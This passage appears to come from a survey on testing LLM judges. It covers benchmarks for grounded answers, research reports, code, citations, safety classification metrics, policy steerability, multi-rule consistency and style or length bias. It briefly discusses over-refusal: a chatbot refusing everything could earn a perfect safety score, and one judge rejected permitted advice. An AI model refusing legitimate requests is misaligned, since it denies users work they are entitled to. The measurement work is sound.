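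*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 response pairs for this kind of judging. It orders the criteria differently from Tan. The judge first checks whether a response was right to answer or refuse, then whether it is faithful, then complete, then concise. Each of the benchmark's eight parts tests one of these steps. Some pairs come from existing human ratings, and others include a deliberately faulty version written by a model.

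The best of 20 models in early 2025 was OpenAI's o1, which picked the right response in both orders for 55.3% of pairs, where guessing would get 25%. Its average combines very different results:

| What the judge must recognise | o1's score (%) |
|---|---|
| Wrong to refuse: the documents contain the answer | 96.0 |
| Right to refuse: they do not | 48.4 |
| More faithful answer to a question | 84.4 |
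| More faithful summary | 59.2 |
| More complete answer to a question | 48.4 |
| More complete summary | 63.7 |
| More concise answer to a question | 15.3 |
| More concise summary | 27.0 |

The first two rows suggest that o1 tended to prefer any response that attempted an answer, which would be a serious fault in a system that ought to admit when it doesn't know. The conciseness scores lower the average a lot, but a needlessly long answer can still be correct. Without those two parts, o1's average is 66.7%.

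Some right verdicts also came from wrong reasoning. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations of six judges. When correct verdicts counted only if they were based on the intended criterion, accuracy fell by about 20 points on average. This figure is rough because GPT-4o was itself acting as a judge. Verdicts on refusal and faithfulness were usually based on the right reasons, while those on completeness and conciseness often were not.

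Training on document-based examples seems to help. In *RAGferee*, Coman (2025) reports that reward models of 7 to 24 billion parameters, trained on only 4,000 such examples, beat general reward models of 70 billion or more by 15.5 points on ContextualJudgeBench.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) reports that open models without such training were barely better than chance on the same benchmark. This is weak evidence about prompted judges, because the team didn't ask most of these models for a verdict. Instead, it summed the log-probabilities each model assigned to the words of each response, and longer responses tend to get lower totals. The paper's set of legal pairs is more useful because it labels faithfulness and correctness separately, since an answer can stick to the retrieved passages and still reach the wrong legal conclusion.

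A faithfulness score can mislead if the metric defines faithfulness differently from the user. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a small pilot in which the author labelled 20 responses and compared the labels with RAGAS, a common automatic metric. RAGAS flagged unsupported content in all 20, including five that the author considered clean. It treats anything the documents don't state as unsupported, even "I don't have that information". It agreed with the author on 15 of the 20 responses, but any metric that flags every response would have done the same.

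### Long research reports

This kind of checking is still not easy for the newest models. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the work of AI research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. They had a model insert one specific error into an agent's report or the record of the agent's steps. Two annotators confirmed that the error was present in the edited version and absent from the original. The judge then scored each version separately and succeeded if it gave the original a strictly higher score.

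The best judge succeeded on 47.5% of the reports. On faithfulness errors, the success rate was 51.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 37.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 30.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of the three even though it was one of the two best judges on JudgeBench in the comparison of 21 judges, so its skill at judging hard exam questions did not transfer to finding these errors.

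These judges could score below 50% without doing worse than a coin toss, because a tie counts as a failure. A judge that gives a long report 8 out of 10 may well give it 8 again after one sentence has changed. Judges did much better when they scored a single passage or step at a time. With a rubric, GPT-5.4 rose from 38.0% to 55.3% on reports, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 32.5% to 56.9%. A team that grades long reports should therefore test its judge on passages as well as on whole documents.

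### Code

Programs are convenient for testing judges because running them provides the correctness label. For *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected AI-written solutions to contest problems, ran each problem's tests on them, and paired a solution that passed every test with one that failed. They also made pairs of proposed repairs to a broken program and pairs of proposed test cases, for 5,352 pairs in all. The judge has to pick the correct one from each pair without running any code.

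Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of 26 judges, with 85% on repairs, 82% on new programs and 79% on test cases. Guessing would get 50% on each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't reason at length before answering, averaged 59%. Qwen3-8B, a small model that does, averaged 66% and beat a 70-billion-parameter model trained specifically as a judge, which averaged 56%. Newer models have overtaken all of these, but the advantage of reasoning fits the pattern in the earlier benchmarks.

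The scores depended heavily on which model wrote the code. On new programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked correctly in 90% of pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 73% of those it had written itself. The other judges had the same trouble. Average accuracy across the 12 judges in that comparison differed by the same 17 points, with 79% on Claude's pairs and 62% on Gemini's. The gap is therefore probably due to Gemini's errors being harder to spot, rather than to the own-answer handicap seen in JudgeBench. A judge tested on an older model's mistakes may be less accurate on a newer model's.

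Here too, asking judges to score each program separately from 1 to 5 caused many ties, with about half of the pairs getting equal scores. Qwen3-14B, for example, scored the correct program higher in 45.5% of pairs and the faulty one higher in 7.6%, and tied on the other 46.9%. When it gave the two programs different scores, it was usually right.

### Citations

Research tools also need to check whether a cited page supports the claim attached to it. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) separates whether the source is relevant to the claim from whether it supports the facts. In one of the paper's examples, a report says that a Taylor series is a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant, but it says the sum is infinite.

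The team took one long report on 25 topics and introduced errors into about 60% of its cited claims. This gave 624 claim-source pairs, each with two labels. Six models proposed the labels, and a human reviewer checked all 1,248 and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed.

Leung and colleagues scored eight judges by F1, which combines recall (the share of good citations that the judge accepts) and precision (the share of accepted citations that are good). The judges differed clearly on relevance, with scores from 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.91 for GPT-5-mini. On factual support, scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and all the confidence intervals overlapped.

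The eight may still differ in how well they check facts. Only 18% of the claims, about 115, were supported, so the intervals are wide. The judges also graded the same items, so a paired comparison might still separate them. The two leaders' results also warrant some caution, because GPT-5-mini, which came first on relevance, and Claude Opus 4.6, which came first on support, were among the six models that proposed the labels. On the cases that the human had to settle, GPT-5-mini still came first on relevance, but GPT-5.4-mini overtook Opus on support.

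Judges with similar F1 scores made different mistakes. On factual support, GPT-5.4-mini had an F1 score of 0.67 and GPT-OSS 120B had 0.65, but GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the supported claims and GPT-OSS rejected 47%. These figures imply that about 57% of the claims GPT-5.4-mini accepted were supported, compared with about 84% for GPT-OSS. A publisher worried about false claims would prefer GPT-OSS, while someone who wants to keep as many good citations as possible would prefer GPT-5.4-mini.

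Another weakness of the relevance scores is that the prompt also asked whether the source provides "supporting information for the claims", which overlaps with the second question. All eight judges accepted fewer sources as relevant than the reference labels did, and this wording may partly explain why. Relevance is also hard to judge in general. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports agreement of only 0.30 to 0.34 between the best automatic relevance judgments and those of human assessors, in a 2025 evaluation run with the US standards agency NIST.

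### Choosing the test items

The questions in a correctness test should be about as hard as those the judge will handle in use. A practical way to find them is to copy Tan's method and take the right and wrong answers from the models that the judge will grade. If those models always answer a kind of question correctly, the system may not need a judge for it. The test should also show each pair of answers in both orders, because hard questions can make verdicts less stable. Norman and colleagues found that when the answers swapped places, seven of 16 judges reversed their choice at least 1.5 times as often on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench.

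Where possible, the errors should be ones that models made themselves, as in JudgeBench, CodeJudgeBench and the legal pairs of Franzone and colleagues. An inserted error may clash with the text around it, whereas a model that goes wrong early in a solution often builds a consistent argument on the mistake. In the citation study, judges caught between 86% and nearly 100% of the edited claims, depending on the kind of edit, but they may not catch natural mistakes at the same rate. Inserted errors are still useful for covering a rare but serious type of error, and in a long report they may be the only practical way to know exactly what is wrong and where.

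Questions in daily use may not have known answers, as test questions do. If the judge will work without reference answers, it should be tested without them, or its score will be too high. If reference answers will be available, an expert should verify them first, and the test should include correct responses that are worded very differently from the reference.

Results should be reported by domain, since a judge can be strong in one and weak in another. FARE-8B, a small judge introduced in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, scored 80.3% on a test of judging tool use, ahead of GPT-5's 75.8%. On JudgeBench it scored 55.7%, 29 points behind GPT-5. FARE-8B's training data included many tool calls with inserted errors, which probably explains its high score on tool use.

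### When there is no answer key

These tests work best when someone can establish the right answer, but experts can still disagree even then. Krumdick's financial questions were meant to have unambiguous answers, and the graders had a reference solution. All three verdicts matched for only 54% of the 1,200 responses, and 14% had no clear majority for "correct" or "incorrect".

Krumdick and colleagues left that 14% out of their experiments. This is reasonable for a study of judges, but it makes the test easier than real work, which includes doubtful cases. A team could keep such items in a separate group and check whether the judge's confidence drops on them, without counting any verdict as right or wrong.

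In fields such as legal interpretation or research planning, most cases may be doubtful, and an expert's label on a doubtful case is partly a considered preference. That label is still better than a quick vote from someone who can't follow the argument, but a judge that disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong. In the TASTE study, for example, AI safety researchers agreed with each other about 77% of the time. A judge that matched the labels on such a test 75% of the time might be about as good as another expert. If a judge matched them 85% of the time, we couldn't tell from the labels whether it had better judgment or had just learned the panel's preferences.

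## Testing whether a judge recognises unsafe answers

A judge that is good at spotting wrong answers may still be bad at spotting harmful ones, because an answer can be both correct and dangerous. Safety also needs its own kind of test. A single error count is misleading because a missed harmful answer may get someone hurt, whereas a false alarm usually only annoys a user or wastes a reviewer's time. Unsafe outputs are rare in most systems, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are unsafe outputs. The right label also depends on a written policy, since a newsroom may need descriptions of violence that a homework helper should not produce.

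### Detection and false alarms

Two rates describe a judge that labels outputs as safe or unsafe:

detection rate = unsafe outputs flagged / all unsafe outputs

false-alarm rate = safe outputs flagged / all safe outputs

The detection rate is also called recall or sensitivity, and 1 minus the false-alarm rate is called specificity. Flagging more answers tends to raise both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and flagging fewer tends to lower both, so neither rate means much alone. A score on RewardBench 2's safety domain gives neither rate, because the judge only compares responses there and doesn't flag any as unsafe.

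Suppose a chatbot produces 10,000 outputs, of which 2% are unsafe, and the judge has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 180 of the 200 unsafe outputs and 490 of the 9,800 safe ones. Only 180 of its 670 flags, or about 27%, are right. In general, if p is the share of outputs that are unsafe, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = pD / (pD + (1 - p)F)

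This share is the judge's precision. On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, the same judge would have a precision of 95%, so a team that relied on that figure would find after launch that far more of the judge's flags were wrong than it expected. Perfect detection would raise precision only from 27% to 29%, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise it to 65%. Ranking judges by accuracy would place this one, at 94.9%, below a judge that never flagged anything.

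MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve teachers and schoolchildren, had this problem with its own judges. Over six months, the judges flagged about 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model did not confirm 94% of those failures. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team rewrote many of the judges' instructions to reserve a fail for clear failures and chose a model for each of 21 judges. For 16 of them, the team also counted a failure only if several runs of the same judge all flagged it. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88 while the number of confirmed failures among them rose from 24 to 43, so precision rose from 0.6% to 49%. These figures cover all 21 judges, including ones for reading level and cut-off text, so precision for safety alone may be quite different.

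Requiring several runs to agree can also make a judge miss real failures. If the runs made independent errors, requiring all three to flag an answer would cut the false-alarm rate in the chatbot example from 5% to about 0.01%, but would also cut detection from 90% to 73%. Runs of one model tend to repeat the same errors, so both rates would probably fall less in practice.

To check whether the new judges could still detect failures, Rohlfs and colleagues built 21 sets of obvious failures, 570 cases in total, and the judges caught them all. But the smallest set had only 12 cases, and a perfect score on 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. The team also dropped borderline cases, so the result doesn't show how many subtler failures the judges miss.

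### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

A team comparing several judges may want to combine the two rates into one number. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend one of two equivalent measures:

Youden's J = detection rate - false-alarm rate

balanced accuracy = (detection rate + specificity) / 2 = (J + 1) / 2

Random guessing gives a J of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The judge in the chatbot example has a J of 0.85 and a balanced accuracy of 0.925. If a judge's two rates stay the same, changing the share of unsafe items in the test set changes its accuracy, precision, F1 and kappa, but not its J or balanced accuracy.

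J is particularly useful when the judge's job is to compare how often different models misbehave. If a model's true rate of unsafe outputs is x, the judge will report a rate of

y = Dx + F(1 - x)

The difference between two models' reported rates equals the difference between their true rates multiplied by D - F, which is J. In the example, a model with 2% unsafe outputs appears to have 6.7%, and a model with 4% appears to have 8.4%. Both figures are far too high, but the gap of 1.7 points is close to the true gap of 2. A judge with a J near 0 would show almost no gap.

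Collot and colleagues illustrate the choice of measure with two judges tested on 1,000 items, of which 83 were violations.

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 76% | 57% |
| False-alarm rate | 15% | 8% |
| Precision | 32% | 41% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

They call judge A the correct choice. That is fair if the aim is to compare models, but for filtering or reviewing outputs, the choice depends on how bad each kind of error is. Judge A catches 16 more violations than judge B but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra catch. It is the better choice if a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. If only 2% of outputs were violations, each extra catch would come with about 18 more false alarms.

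In another example from Collot and colleagues, one judge detects 25% of violations and wrongly flags 2.5% of the outputs without violations, while a second detects 20% and has no false alarms. Balanced accuracy is slightly higher for the first judge, at 0.61 against 0.60. But if 2% of outputs were violations, about 83% of the first judge's flags would be wrong, while all of the second's would be right. A team with few reviewers could sensibly prefer the second. Collot and colleagues advise looking at the separate error rates as well as balanced accuracy.

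They also ran 100,000 simulations in which a team picks one of three judges to rank five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulated judges had detection and false-alarm rates drawn at random from 0 to 100%, so many were useless, and the advantage of balanced accuracy may be smaller on a realistic shortlist. The method also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates for every model it grades, which would not hold if it were lenient towards models from its own family.

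### Following a policy that differs from the usual one

All of these rates take the labels as given, but the labels come from a policy, and a judge may not apply the policy in its prompt. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested this on 13 judges, ten general models and three trained for safety. Its standard policy covers misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. Neutral information on these topics counts as safe, except for child sexual exploitation, which is always unsafe.

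The team measured two properties of each judge. Sensitivity to context is the share of verdicts that change when the prompt includes an explanation of an unfamiliar term or event. Steerability is the share that change when the prompt contains a different policy. Since a verdict can also change from right to wrong, the team checked the results against human labels.

Explanations helped when the terms were new. On 194 English prompts with slang or events from after July 2024, they raised the judges' F1 scores by 0.06 on average, or about 10%. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3's score fell slightly. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, explanations of regional terms brought no consistent benefit, probably because most judges could already recognise the terms. Irrelevant explanations did little harm. Newer models will recognise much of the slang from 2024 but have the same trouble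 with later terms.

Judges were much worse at following a changed policy. Under one variant, any mention of self-harm counted as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Under another, any mention of the five topics counted as unsafe, even a request for resources on self-harm. On the multilingual prompts, these variants should have changed over 15% of the verdicts, but judges changed only about 5% on average. Their accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points.

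Removing the standard policy from the prompt changed accuracy by at most about 2 points. A high score under an ordinary policy is therefore weak evidence that the judge is using the policy, because the judge may have learned similar standards in training.

The judges could follow strange rules when the rules did not conflict with their safety training. Most scored above 95% on texts about sports and other harmless topics when told that only mentions of ball sports were unsafe. But under the same rule, the two Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, wrongly flagged between 15% and 45% of harmful prompts as unsafe. Some developers may want this resistance, since a judge whose standards can be overridden by a prompt is easy to misuse, but it is a problem for a team with a legitimate policy of its own.

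Alloula's team also replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2" but kept the definitions. This more than doubled steerability on the multilingual prompts. Under the self-harm and sexual-content variant, balanced accuracy on these prompts rose from 57.5% to 68.1%. Across all the datasets and both variants, neutral labels improved balanced accuracy in eight of ten comparisons. In one of the other two, it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, about the level of guessing. Neutral labels are easy to try, but a team would have to test them on its own policy.

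Accuracy did not predict which judges were steerable. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least. With 13 judges, only a correlation above about 0.55 would be statistically significant, so a weaker correlation could exist. The prompts told the judges to answer without explanation, and judges that can reason through a policy at length might follow it better.

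### One rule or fifty-seven

Real policies can have dozens of rules, and a judge may read a rule differently when it appears among many others. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 500 conversations, using 57 short rules based on the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

In one conversation, a parent asks whether a 10-year-old can safely take melatonin to sleep, and the chatbot gives doses and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it checked all 57 rules together.

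The team scored each verdict as 1 for a violation, ½ for unsure and 0 for no violation. A judge is consistent on a conversation if

verdict on the whole set = highest verdict on any single rule

The judges were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when given two rules, and on 40% to 80% when given all 57. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate when judged in the full set, and nearly all the changes were towards leniency. When the judges had to write a verdict on every rule before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched the individual verdicts, so the inconsistency was not simply a failure to combine them correctly.

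Without human labels, we can't tell whether the single-rule verdicts were right. Many of the largest changes involved style rules, such as being concise or warm, which a judge may apply too strictly when it looks at one rule at a time. False alarms also accumulate over separate checks. If a judge had a 2% false-alarm rate on each rule and its errors were independent, it would wrongly find at least one violation in 4% of harmless conversations when checking two rules, and in 68% when checking 57. This could explain some of the growth in inconsistency.

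The leniency still matters because it also affected rules meant to be absolute. In a version of the test that ranked the rules by authority, Liao and colleagues counted a judge as inconsistent on a conversation only if it missed a violation of one of the 20 top-ranking rules or reported an overall violation that no single-rule check supported. Every judge was still inconsistent on at least 20% of conversations.

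Instructions alone did not reliably fix the inconsistency. Making the judge give a verdict on each rule reduced it for three models but increased it for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Glimmer. Adding the authority ranks also helped three judges and hurt two. Training Gemma 4 31B to match its overall verdicts to its verdicts on individual rules worked better, reducing its inconsistency on new conversations from 71% to 38%. The trained model changed 36% of its overall verdicts but only 4% of its verdicts on individual rules.

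Rewriting the rules also helped, without any change to the judge. An automated process looked for conversations on which the rules were ambiguous, then revised the rules by adding explicit exceptions and priorities. With the two best versions, 18% and 21% of conversations became consistent, while about 4% became inconsistent. A person would need to check that the rewritten rules keep the policy's meaning.

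Vague rules also make it hard to determine the right verdict. In *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, judge models applied 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude to 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chats. For 20 rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the scenarios. If a safety test includes rules like these, some of a judge's apparent errors will be faults in the policy.

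### Kinds of harm and languages

Agreement between judges also depends on the type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges on two groups of questions. One group consisted of requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance. The other involved violence, extremism, self-harm and crime. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses, and each judge answered six yes-or-no questions about them.

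The table shows how much the judges agreed on the English responses. Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa but works for more than two judges. The figures in brackets are raw agreement.

| Criterion | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and similar harms |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a refusal? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95.5%) |
| Is it safe? | -0.04 (73.8%) | 0.60 (92.0%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90.1%) | 0.78 (90.2%) |
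| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 (77.1%) | 0.52 (77.2%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82.2%) | 0.52 (80.6%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85.4%) | 0.03 (53.8%) |

On the safety of regulated advice, the judges agreed no more than they would by chance. One strict judge could explain much of this. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice as unsafe because it held that a language model shouldn't give it, while the others were more permissive. Six judges form 15 pairs, five of which include Haiku. If Haiku had rejected every response and the others had accepted every one, raw agreement would have been 67%. The judges had no detailed policy on financial advice to apply when deciding whether a response was safe, so Haiku's stricter standard was not necessarily a mistake.

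The judges agreed better on violence, but GPT-4o-mini refused most of the violent requests or replied with standard disclaimers, so the judges were often assessing a refusal, which is easy to recognise. They might not agree as well on responses that actually gave violent instructions. The study also had no human labels, so their agreement doesn't establish that they were right.

Individual judges also changed their verdicts when the team translated the same responses into other languages. On a scale where 1 means identical verdicts in all six languages, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.80 for the safety of responses about violence but 0.46 for regulated advice. In one case, it marked a Hindi translation as unsafe for lacking a warning, but accepted the English original, which also lacked one. Translation errors may explain some of the changes, because the team used Google Translate.

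Tests with prompts written in each language also suggest that a judge's results in one language may not hold in another. In the tests by Alloula and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the most accurate judge in Korean but only seventh in Japanese. The exact ranks are uncertain because each language had only about 195 prompts.

### Changes of wording and source

Other research from 2025 and 2026, which Alloula and colleagues review, found that small changes to a judge's prompt or to the response being judged could change the safety verdict. Some judges also agreed well with people on one benchmark but did badly on data from a different source.

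To test the effect of wording, Vishnubhotla's team had a model rewrite each response about regulated advice in ten ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching safety verdicts in only 78% of comparisons between these versions. Some of the differing verdicts may have been justified, because the rewrites included a more confident recommendation and a more cautious one, and a confident financial recommendation can be riskier.

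When Alloula and colleagues reworded their judging prompt in three ways without changing its meaning, most judges' accuracy stayed about the same. Individual verdicts can still change without affecting accuracy, if as many become wrong as become right. A safety test should therefore compare verdicts item by item. It should also include material from more than one source.

### The item sets a safety test needs

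A set of clearly harmful outputs measures how often the judge detects harm where a miss matters most. The set should cover each kind of harm the policy forbids, with separate results for each, because a judge that catches violent threats may miss dangerous medical advice. It should exclude refusals of harmful requests, because too many of them would make the judge look good at detecting harm when it was only recognising refusals.

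Borderline but harmless items test for false alarms. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderators, includes a sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. In its tests, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B flagged the sentence, while Gemma 2 9B did not. These are small, old models, but the example shows the kind of item to include. A set of difficult items like this one will overstate the false-alarm rate in normal use, so a team also needs a random sample of ordinary outputs to estimate how many flags its reviewers will receive.

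For policy-dependent items, the correct label must change when the policy changes. The team can run the judge on these items with the team's policy, with a modified version and with no policy. If the verdicts barely differ, the judge is relying on its own standards. The judge should see the full policy during testing if it will see the full policy in use. The team can also test the few absolute rules separately to find violations that the judge misses when given all the rules together.

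Each language the system supports needs its own items and its own detection and false-alarm rates. Translations of the same items make it easy to compare verdicts across languages, but they miss local slang and references, so the test set should also include items written by native speakers.

Testing whether a judge recognises over-refusal requires a set of responses that wrongly refuse reasonable requests. The borderline set can't cover this, because it tests whether the judge wrongly flags harmless answers. If a judge treats every refusal as a good response, a chatbot could get a perfect safety score by refusing to answer anything. MagicSchool has a separate judge for refusals of legitimate educational requests.

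## Style, length, answer order and repeatability

Two answers can be equally correct and safe but differ in quality because one is clearer or has a tone that suits the reader better. A judge may fairly reward clarity and tone, as long as they don't outweigh correctness. Length and formatting can matter too, depending on the request. Numbered steps help someone assembling a bookcase but look odd in a condolence letter. A verdict should never depend on features such as which answer came first, which model wrote it, or how many blank lines it contains.

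A tester can check whether answer order affects the verdict by swapping the answers and changing nothing else. If the verdict changes more often than it does when the judge repeats the task with the same order, the order is causing errors. Length is harder to test, because longer answers sometimes deserve to win. The tester needs correctness labels, human preferences or clear instructions from the user to know how much length should matter.

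### What judges rewarded in 2024

Much of the concern about style arose with older LLM judges. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked whether models that an LLM judge rates highly also do well on tests with known answers. They built SOS-Bench by combining 19 existing benchmarks, with 152,380 items, into three groups: world knowledge (which includes maths, coding and reasoning), instruction following, and safety. Safety has about 129,000 items but instruction following has only 740, so the instruction-following scores have wide margins of error.

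The judge's scores came from Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 questions on which GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. The table shows results for small Llama 3 models trained on three datasets, before and after a second round of training on preference data. The last column shows the judge's percentage score for each model against the older GPT-4.

| Training data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judge's score |
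|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu, then preferences | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, then preferences | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat, then preferences | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

Preference training always raised the judge's score and lowered the knowledge score. The fully trained Magpie model scored below the plain Tulu model on all three objective measures, yet the judge gave it 40.8 and Tulu 4.3.

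The paper's data are too limited to support its abstract's claim that judge preferences do not correlate with these concrete measures. When Feuer and colleagues compared rankings of eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto had a correlation of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. With only eight models, a 95% interval around 0.51 runs from about -0.3 to 0.9, so the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one.

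The team also looked at how judges weighed different qualities. They changed the judging prompt so that the judge first compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The prompt told the judge not to favour longer responses. For each criterion, the team calculated how closely models' scores on it tracked their overall scores, averaged over four judges:

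| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These figures don't prove that style caused the verdicts, because a judge that rated an answer highly for another reason may also have given it a good style score. Most models had nearly identical safety scores, so safety could explain little of the difference between models.

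A second experiment tested cause and effect more directly by editing the answers of the fully trained Magpie model. Making them sarcastic cut the judge's score by 96%, and making them concise cut it by 63%. Changing one important fact in each answer cut it by only 13%. This comparison isn't entirely fair to the judge, GPT-4o-mini, because the sarcastic and concise edits rewrote the whole answer, while the factual edit could be very small. In the paper's example, the factual edit changes only one sentence in a long plan for building a chatbot, so that it advises against putting data into a consistent format. The concise version of the same plan also lost some useful explanation, so it may have deserved part of its penalty.

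### Right and wrong answers in three styles

To separate style from correctness, a test needs right and wrong answers in the same range of styles. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is such a test for reward models, with about 1,300 prompts on chat, maths, code and safety. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers. For chat, the team prompted GPT-4o to insert a factual error into a correct answer. For maths and code, they sampled several answers to each problem and kept one right and one wrong. For safety, the wrong answer is either a needless refusal or a harmful reply from an uncensored Llama model.

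Each answer then appears in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. The three right versions and three wrong versions form nine pairs, and the judge should prefer the right answer in all nine.

One prompt asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The short right answer explains that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, in which the cat is both alive and dead until someone observes it. The short wrong answer is almost the same but names quantum entanglement, which is a link between particles. The longer versions add background such as the physicist's name and the radioactive atom in the box, with the same right or wrong term. The nine comparisons fall into three levels of difficulty:

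| | Wrong, short | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right, detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In an easy comparison, the right answer has the more elaborate style, so a judge that favors long, formatted answers picks correctly. For example, the detailed explanation of superposition is paired with the one-sentence claim about entanglement. A normal comparison pairs two answers of the same style, such as the two short ones, so the judge has to detect the wrong term. In a hard comparison, the short right answer is paired with a longer wrong one, so a preference for detail pushes the judge toward the wrong answer.

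Liu and colleagues report one reward model's scores for similar answers to this question. The short right answer got 4.48, the short wrong answer 4.47 and a longer wrong answer 4.66. The model got the normal comparison, between the two short answers, right by 0.01 points. It got the hard one, between the short right answer and the longer wrong one, wrong by 0.18. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the right answer has a 50.2% chance of being preferred in the normal comparison and a 45.5% chance in the hard one. Liu and colleagues don't report a score for a longer right answer. If extra length had raised its score by the same 0.19 points, it would have got 4.67 and won the easy comparison, against the short wrong answer, by 0.20.

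The table shows accuracy over the whole benchmark for four reward models. Guessing would get 50% in every column.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The Skywork model had the best average but did worse than guessing on the hard comparisons, with accuracy of 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code. The last two models, BTRM and SOLAR, have almost the same average, but BTRM tended to choose elaborate answers and SOLAR plain ones. A tester should therefore look at easy accuracy minus hard accuracy as well as the average. This gap is 56 points for BTRM and -12 for SOLAR, and would be near zero for a judge that ignored style.

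Some of the gap may reflect differences in content as well as style. The short maths answers average about 320 tokens and the formatted ones 720, so the short versions may leave out steps that help a reader to check the result. The only style features that RM-Bench covers are length and Markdown. Liu and colleagues noticed that one reward model strongly preferred code with no explanation, a preference that RM-Bench doesn't measure.

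Asking a judge for separate scores doesn't necessarily separate style from correctness. Nemotron scores correctness and verbosity separately, but its correctness scores clearly distinguished right answers from wrong ones only in the safety part. In maths and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. These reward models all date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current judges, but the test design would work just as well with new ones.

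### Length in newer judges

Recent results suggest that newer judges may be less sensitive to length. Norman and colleagues tested how strongly the verdicts of 21 judges on MT-Bench correlated with the difference in length between the two answers. The highest correlation was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini, and all but three were below 0.005. At 0.01, length would account for about a hundredth of one percent of the variation in verdicts. They caution that they used one comparison prompt and one measure of length, and they don't claim that length bias has disappeared for other prompts and tasks.

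The correlations are also surprisingly small. Even if length had no effect, chance would typically produce a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02, positive or negative, with 2,391 comparisons. The judges saw the same items and often agreed, so their 21 results are not independent, but values this close to zero are still odd.

One possible cause is that the judges saw each pair in both orders. When the answers swap places, a consistent judge's verdict changes from A to B. If the calculation didn't also reverse the sign of the length difference, the two verdicts would cancel out, and the correlation would be near zero however strongly the judge favored long answers. The individual verdicts, which the team plans to release, would show whether this happened.

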